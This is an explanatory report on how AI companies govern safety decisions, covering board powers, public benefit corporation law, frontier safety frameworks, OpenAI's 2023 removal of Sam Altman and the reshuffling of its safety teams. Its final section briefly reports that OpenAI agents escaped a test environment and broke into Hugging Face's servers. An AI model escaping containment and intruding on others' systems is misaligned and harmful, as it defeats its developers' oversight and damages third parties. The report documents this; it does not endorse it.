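# How leaders' commitment to safety differs across the large AI companies, and what governance can do about it

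## Who decides on safety at an AI company, and how outsiders can tell what they want

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Meta, which owns Facebook. "Safety" at these companies mostly means preventing severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or escaping its developers' control. All five have published policies on these risks, but their leaders differ in how much delay, expense and disclosure they will accept to reduce them. The law leaves most of those choices to the companies.

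Safety decisions can therefore depend a good deal on who the leaders are. Person-dependence is the degree to which a safety decision would change if someone else held the post. To judge it, outsiders have to know who has the power to decide and what that person wants. Company documents are a fair guide to who has the power, but outsiders mostly have to infer what the person wants.

### Who can decide

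The chief executive runs the company day to day and often has the last word on a release. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal advisory group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place decides whether the model is safe enough. The safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and designs the safeguards, but it has no legal standing of its own. It can stop a release only if the chief executive or the board has given it that power, and whoever gave the power can usually take it back.

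The board of directors sits above the chief executive. The most relevant rules here are Delaware's, because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company or directs those who do. It normally appoints the officers and can dismiss them. It can also delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, though not the power to change the bylaws, so a board could lawfully let three of its members halt a release.

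Directors cannot easily check a company's safety work themselves, so they depend on what management tells them. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. The rule is reasonable, since no director can rerun the company's tests, but a director who never hears of a failed test has probably broken no duty.

Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove any director without giving a reason. This gives a controlling shareholder, a person or group with enough votes to decide shareholder matters, more power than most job titles suggest. In its rules on conflicts of interest, the Delaware Code also treats someone with at least a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder if those votes and their authority over management together give them as much power as a majority would.

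Whoever holds most of a company's shareholder votes may still not choose most of its directors. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, but a trust whose members have no financial stake appoints four of the seven directors. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares controls both the votes and the board, and Alphabet is roughly in that position with Google DeepMind. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has similar power with much less stock. It owns about 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but, as Stokel-Walker notes, appoints and removes all of that company's directors.

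Formal power also doesn't fully determine who decides. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a more general difficulty in studying boards, which is that the factors that determine who sits on a board are hard to separate from those that determine what it does. A board may never object because its members simply agree with the chief executive, or because the chief executive picked members who would agree.

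### What the public benefit form changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Such corporations are for-profit, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as a means to benefit stockholders.

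No court had ruled on the directors' side of this until July 2026. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered money on terms that would raise their combined stake from around 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who approved the deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price, but Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such single aim. He then applied a safe harbor in the statute, under which a decision that involves the balance satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

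Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that the boards of public benefit corporations should have significant protection and flexibility. Stockholders would therefore struggle to win a lawsuit against a board that held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, and just as much against one that weighed the danger and released the model anyway.

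This legal form lets a company be cautious but does little to require it. The people a model might harm cannot enforce the balance. Only stockholders can, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a very large listed company, $2 million is a small holding, so the safe harbor is the main obstacle. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

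### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is the closest thing these companies have to a rulebook. It is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, divide a complete framework into four parts:

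1. Risk identification covers the harms the company looks for, including a process for finding harms nobody has listed yet.
2. Risk analysis and evaluation sets how much danger the company will tolerate, then turns that into pairs of thresholds. If the model reaches a certain level of ability, the safeguards must reach a matching level of strength. If they fall short, development or release pauses.
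3. Risk treatment consists of the safeguards themselves: security against theft of the model, barriers to misuse, and evidence that the model will not escape its developers' control.
4. Risk governance settles who decides and who checks the deciders.

For example, a test might measure how far a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the model scored above a certain level, the company would have to show that its filters stop nearly all requests for this kind of help before it let customers use the model.

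Few real frameworks are that definite. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues read, all from 2025 or earlier, most companies qualified major steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who held a veto. xAI's commitment was that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The texts also change often. METR's *Published company policies* page shows nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Revision makes sense while the science is young, but the people a framework constrains can usually edit it.

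### Whether the person at the top matters

Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that a company's choices partly reflect its senior managers' backgrounds. Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory* explains that executives face more information than anyone can absorb, so their values and experience filter what they notice and how they interpret it. Managers have more influence in industries that give them more freedom, such as computing, than in those that give them less, such as natural gas. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to measure this influence by following slightly over 500 executives who moved between large American companies. After they accounted for each company's lasting habits, the year and the company's changing finances, adding a term for each manager explained on average more than four further percentage points of the variation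 in company policies, and about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. The main weakness of this method is that boards choose managers who already fit their plans. If a board that has decided to expand hires an expansionist, the new manager appears to have caused the expansion, so Bertrand and Schoar claimed no causal estimate. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no unusual shift in policy when chief executives left for reasons outside the company's control, but large shifts after other departures, which suggests that boards anticipate the change when they choose a successor. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting Managerial "Style"*, assigned managers to companies at random in the data and got results generally as strong as the real ones, so much of the measured effect may be a statistical artifact.

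This literature measures outcomes such as debt and acquisitions, so drawing a numerical estimate for AI safety from it would be a stretch. The objection about fit still applies, but more to some companies than others. Where a board or parent company appoints the leader, the leader's caution may reflect that of the board or parent. The objection is weaker for founders who control the votes, because nobody selected them and nobody can easily replace them.

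### Five routes from attitude to decision

A leader's lack of concern for safety usually affects decisions through ordinary management choices, such as whom the safety staff report to, so the leader rarely has to overrule them outright. If safety staff report to the head of products, bad test results go through someone whose targets depend on the launch. Reporting to the chief executive gets the results to the top, but the board may still not see them. Other high-risk industries also have an internal audit unit, which checks whether controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and it was unclear whether that officer made the decisions or challenged them.

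Leaders can also affect safety less visibly, through how they divide computing power and staff. Thorough testing takes chips and researchers that the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers. Leaders can cut the safety team's share without changing any policy. The team still runs its tests but makes fewer attempts to draw out dangerous behavior, and a weak search that finds nothing can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

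A chief executive who announces a launch date before testing begins also sets how long the testing can last. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least half marks for defining a procedure for the final release decision, the group's best result on decision-making. But even with a procedure, someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, at a time when competitors may be about to release their own models.

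Leaders also largely decide what the company publishes and when. They can release full test results, a summary or very little, on launch day or months later. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when so little disclosure is required.

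Through lobbying, a leader's attitude to safety affects more than their own company. A chief executive can call for regulation in a speech while the company's lobbyists try to narrow the bill or a trade group it funds opposes the bill altogether. Lobbying for a rule that binds every competitor can also make caution easier, since no single company loses business by following it. US federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took.

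### Stated and revealed commitment

Stated commitment is what leaders say about safety in speeches, essays, pledges and published policies. Revealed commitment is what their decisions on releases, budgets, staffing, disclosure and lobbying show. A frontier safety framework is evidence only of stated commitment until the company makes a decision that follows or breaks it. Safety grades that outsiders base on such documents also reflect stated commitment, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice.

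A company's actions are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its statements, but only when the company gave something up to take them. A promise not to release a dangerous model is weak evidence if the company has no such model. A delayed release is stronger evidence, provided the company delayed it for safety and not because it was short of chips. A company can also be more committed than its statements suggest, if it does careful work that it never publicizes.

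Public evidence about all this varies a great deal in quality. Ranked roughly from most to least trustworthy:

1. Sworn testimony. Lying under oath is a crime, and opposing lawyers can confront a witness with emails. The bias comes from the setting: witnesses answer the questions that lawyers choose to ask, and many have a side in the dispute.
2. Securities filings. A company that misleads investors risks lawsuits and penalties. Its lawyers therefore list every conceivable danger, which makes it hard to tell which ones worry the leadership, and safety tends to appear as a risk to the business.
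3. Charters and other binding documents. These are excellent evidence of who can appoint, remove or overrule whom. They are biased toward formal power and give no sign of whether anyone would dare to use it.
4. Observed conduct. Release dates, departures and published test results are hard to fake. Outsiders see only the conduct that surfaces, though, and have to supply the motive themselves.
5. Press leaks. A leak may be the only account of a private argument. It often comes from somebody who lost that argument, and reporters can seldom publish enough for readers to check it.
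6. Public statements. These cost almost nothing and suit their audience, whether that is recruits, customers or legislators. A statement deserves more weight if it is specific enough to prove false later, or if it hurts the speaker.

The ranking reflects how far to believe each kind of evidence, not how much it contributes. A charter can establish who has the power to dismiss a chief executive without showing what the chief executive wants. Conduct ranks fourth because the motives behind it are easy to misread, even though revealed commitment consists almost entirely of conduct. The strongest cases combine conduct with evidence of its motive, for example when testimony explains why a company moved a release date.

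### Four questions for any safeguard

Some teams, boards, trusts and rules exist to make safety depend less on the leader. To judge whether one of them does this, it helps to ask whether it gets the information it needs, whether it has the authority to stop or change a decision, whether the people it checks can remove its members or rewrite its powers, and whether anyone has ever used it.

A hypothetical company's board has set up a safety committee of three outside directors, who may halt any release. Before one model launch, the safety team asks for three weeks of testing and gets eight days, so it doesn't finish the test on biological weapons. The head of product reduces the team's report to two slides, and two days before the launch the committee reads that the model "passed all completed tests". The directors ask some sensible questions and let the launch go ahead.

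The committee has the authority to halt a release, but that authority is nearly useless because everything the committee knows came through the executive who most wanted the launch. The directors cannot act on a missing test they have not heard about. Anyone who read the committee's charter would probably still be reassured, and the directors are probably safe from liability because they relied in good faith on an officer's report.

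The board created the committee by resolution and can abolish it the same way. A chief executive with a majority of the shareholder votes could also replace the directors. The committee has never stopped a release, but that would also be true if every model had been safe, so outsiders can't tell from its record whether it would stop an unsafe one.

The information problem would be fairly easy to fix. The board could have the safety team send its full report straight to the committee, give the committee its own technical adviser, and let it set a minimum testing period. Durability is harder to achieve, because whoever controls the votes would have to give up some of that control.

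## OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had about as much legal power over their chief executive as directors can have. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Nonprofits have no owners, so no shareholder could vote the directors out, and the independent directors held no stock in the subsidiary. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

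Former directors and executives testified under oath when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April and May 2026. Their testimony supports the explanation that safety mattered mainly because the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. This explanation is narrower and has better evidence behind it than one leading theory from the week of the removal, reported by Fortune (2023), that the directors thought Altman was moving too quickly.

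### The board and its case against Altman

The board had six members, including Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes, so if he and Brockman were opposed, all four of the others had to support it.

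In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had for at least a year considered removing Altman, but that it was not feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for reasons he could not recall. The board had the same legal powers before and after they left, but its willingness to use them as a safeguard depended on who its members were.

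After Sutskever described his concerns to the independent directors, one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

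Toner had her own dispute with Altman over a paper she co-published in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him at the time. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and, at least at one point, supported her removal. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

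### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, according to The Verge Today, the four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though he was to keep his job. Brockman quit that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more people who left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

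Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors even when he spoke to them, and he called their handling of the matter "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Over the weekend, Fortune reported, OpenAI told employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications". This ruled out most of the reasons that might have led staff to accept such a sudden decision.

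Murati and other executives eventually gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, which would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer makes some legal sense, because OpenAI's stated mission was that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should benefit all of humanity, and a nonprofit with that purpose could in principle serve it better by closing. The answer was unlikely to reassure employees who heard about it. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that they did not exist in November 2023.

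Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors also held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

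By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, many about whether he could return. During those days he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

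On Monday 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which according to Fortune (2023) left Microsoft with the best of both worlds. By then, hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a letter that called on the board to resign and threatened that they would leave for Microsoft too. The letter gathered more than 750 signatures, nearly the whole staff, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati and Sutskever were among those who signed.

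Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a company without its leaders or researchers would not have fetched that price. When Musk's lawyer later asked whether he had worried about his own equity that weekend, Sutskever said he had not.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

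### Whether safety was the cause

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. According to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided one new model did not need this review. Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo.

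The memo is weak evidence on this point. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that everything he knew about the episode came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony is better evidence because Altman made the statement to her. But it supports the claim that Altman misled a colleague about whether a review was required, not that he released a dangerous model.

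TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarizes two other episodes from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*. Board members found that Altman had misstated which enhancements to GPT-4 had safety approval. They also found that he had not told them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its public release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that the test began without the safety committee's approval. No account suggests that the test harmed anyone. It mattered to the board because a business partner could apparently bypass the main safety check, and because Altman had not told them about it.

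The directors and Sutskever connected this conduct to safety in general terms. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever said Altman's behavior was "not conducive to safe AGI". According to Piedmont Exedra's report from the courtroom, McCauley was concerned that the nonprofit board might not be exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. None of them is on record saying that the board removed him to stop a particular release.

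A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the removal. The firm interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also concluded that the board's original announcement had described its reasons accurately. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

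The review is limited because the board that commissioned it was created by the deal that brought Altman back, and because outsiders have only the summary. Sutskever, who had little reason to protect the new board, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he felt too removed to judge the investigation itself. In a joint statement responding to the review, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

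Altman agreed with part of this at the trial. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" with the directors and "a big difference of opinion", and attributed the board's complaints to misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said. OpenAI's side also called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board, who testified that in his experience the company did not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he was not a director during the events of 2023.

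WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with the former directors' testimony, because a director can have no objection to any current product and still want to remove a chief executive who misstates what the safety reviewers approved. Safety made the dishonesty more serious, but it probably wasn't necessary for the decision, since much of the memo concerned ordinary management problems. Sutskever said, for example, that Altman told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Boards often dismiss chief executives they no longer believe, whatever the company makes. The talks with Anthropic hint that safety mattered more to some directors than to others, since Toner had recently praised Anthropic's approach to it. However, only Sutskever's account of those talks is available, and he did not give the other directors' reasons.

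The witnesses also had interests of their own, since Sutskever and Murati had both founded competing companies. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, however, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so testifying against Altman did not obviously benefit him financially. Murati's testimony is perhaps the most persuasive, because she described Altman as deceptive but also said she had wanted him to stay.

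### What the trial decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. He sought the removal of both men and about $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). His lawyers used the events of November 2023 mainly to attack Altman's credibility and to argue that OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

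On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The statute of limitations gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality".

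The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman had lied to his board or whether OpenAI handled its models safely. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. Some of the testimony that sounded most damaging also rested on assumptions. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. They asked him to assume that the chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board could not tolerate a chief executive who did this, even if the model turned out to be safe.

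### Why the dismissal failed

The directors controlled the corporation, but most of its value lay in a few hundred people who could leave. Leaving usually costs employees their pay and any stock they have not yet received. Microsoft removed much of that cost. According to The American Bazaar, within 24 hours of the dismissal it had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, and it estimated the cost at nearly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Either sum suggests that Microsoft expected to compensate people for the OpenAI stock they would lose.

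Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. This may well be true, since he had little need to demand it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would have had both the researchers and the chips, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little. According to California Insider, Toner testified that Microsoft played a critical, if indirect, role in how OpenAI ended up.

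For a director who cared about safety, this was close to the worst outcome, because Altman and his researchers would have continued the same work inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority. An employee who cared about safety could have signed the letter for the same reason, without thinking that Altman had been honest, so the letter is a poor measure of how staff rated his conduct. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but both ended up asking for him back. Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, but also that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

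The threat to leave also became more credible as more employees joined it. Employees who expected most of their colleagues to leave had more reason to go themselves, because the company might soon be worthless. Loyalty to Altman, fear of a collapse and the value of their shares all gave employees reason to join the threat, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

The directors could have weakened these pressures by explaining themselves. McCauley testified that while they kept silent, they heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Employees had almost no other account to compare with this one. Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although she had provided much of it herself. The directors may have stayed silent partly because publishing Sutskever's memo would have shown that she was its main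 source. Their evidence was also mostly unchecked. The memo named several people who could confirm or deny its claims, but Sutskever testified that he had spoken to none of those he was asked about and did not recall discussing with other directors whether to do so.

WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, notice to important parties or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The criticism is fair, but slower methods had risks too. A full inquiry would have required interviewing people who reported to Altman, and he would probably have heard about it within days. If he had then persuaded even one of the four directors to change sides, the others would have lost their majority. An outside law firm might have managed such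 an inquiry discreetly. The directors could at least have prepared an explanation for staff and called Nadella an hour before the announcement.

### The four questions

The directors often did not get the information they needed. Toner testified that they frequently learned of major developments at OpenAI from Twitter, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Shivon Zilis, an earlier board member, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" when the company released ChatGPT without telling them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly neutral, but she and Toner agree on this point. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. The directors ended up relying on accounts of Altman from two executives who worked for him. If the Deployment Safety Board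 had reported to the directors after each review, they could have checked Altman's statements about approvals without Murati's screenshots. The new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024, which could help with misconduct, but only if someone decides to call.

The directors had ample authority, and WilmerHale accepted that they had used it lawfully. But dismissal is a drastic remedy for a safety problem. The directors could have blocked the release of any model to users, including Microsoft's users, until the safety reviewers had reported to them in writing. Staff would probably not have resigned over such a rule, though Altman would still have had to carry it out. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI has since given its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an explicit power to halt a release, so its directors now have a milder option.

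The board's position looked durable because nobody outside it could vote its members out, but they agreed to leave as part of the settlement that kept the company together. Their legal protection against removal mattered little once they thought that staying would leave them nothing to govern. Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board in a text thread that GeekWire described after Nadella's testimony, and Microsoft's chief technology officer answered one name with a "strong, strong no". The new members had more experience of running large organizations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until its leaders closed her team in 2024, testified that she worried they lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

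The board used its power, which is rare, but Altman's reinstatement probably made a second attempt harder, because any director considering it would know that nearly all the staff once threatened to follow him out. To succeed, a future board would need evidence it had checked and could publish on the first day, and a successor the researchers would work for.

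## OpenAI's safety teams are built, merged and dissolved

The staff who review the safety of OpenAI's models answer to management, not to the board, and management can reorganize them whenever it likes. Since 2023, OpenAI's leaders have closed three teams with some connection to safety, put a fourth under a research executive and divided up the work of a fifth.

| Team | Work | What OpenAI did with it |
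|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people | Announced it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | Announced it in October 2023 and divided its work by subject in July 2026 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on policies for AGI | Closed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Formed it in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026 |
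| Safety Systems | Tests and safeguards for models that OpenAI plans to release | Put it under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026 |

### The promise of 20% of computing power

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which worked on what to do when AI systems become too capable for people to judge their output. Developers train models partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working if the raters cannot tell sound code from code with a hidden flaw. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

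The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's capacity later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule. It could have given the team a quarter of the total each year or nearly all of it in the fourth year, and outsiders had no way to check which it chose. Still, few AI companies have put a number on the resources they give to safety, and this one was specific enough for people to notice when the team didn't get the promised computing power.

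In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that its computing budget stayed far below the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but Leike wrote under his own name that month that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. If OpenAI had kept the team, it could have argued that more than three of the pledge's four years remained.

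Leike resigned in mid-May, within days of Sutskever's resignation. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then merged the team's work into its wider research, according to Fortune.

The board crisis may explain part of this. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, and was rarely seen after Altman returned. A team that competes for chips needs somebody senior to argue for it, and by early 2024 Superalignment may have had nobody left with much influence. If so, the team's budget depended on its leader's standing as well as on what the chief executive wanted.

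More people left over the summer. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. They included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its work on alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions. He went to Anthropic.

### The teams that followed

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. He left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*), and OpenAI closed the team. His explanation was milder than Leike's. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, though he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. His team only gave advice, so closing it removed no check on any release, but it left OpenAI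 without a group whose main job was to ask whether the company was ready.

Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, although Gizmodo describes it as apparently that team's successor. OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support function that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, so it would be an exaggeration to count its closure as the loss of a safeguard. When OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, its leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

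The Preparedness team mattered more to releases because it tested whether a model had reached one of the dangerous capability levels defined in OpenAI's frontier safety framework. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on reasoning in 2024, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team. Hiring him is moderate evidence of revealed commitment, since a senior specialist from a direct competitor is expensive and can probably ask for concessions. Several former OpenAI staff had already gone to Anthropic, according to *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026), so the hire also shows that safety staff move in both directions between the two companies.

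### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had taken over in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left to help found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI was merging its safety and research organizations when Heidecke announced his departure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on a Wired report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whom he made vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

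Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them much more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. That is a sensible argument for moving safety staff closer to the researchers, but it treats the faster schedule as fixed. Another chief research officer might have asked for more time between releases instead.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI also revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams.

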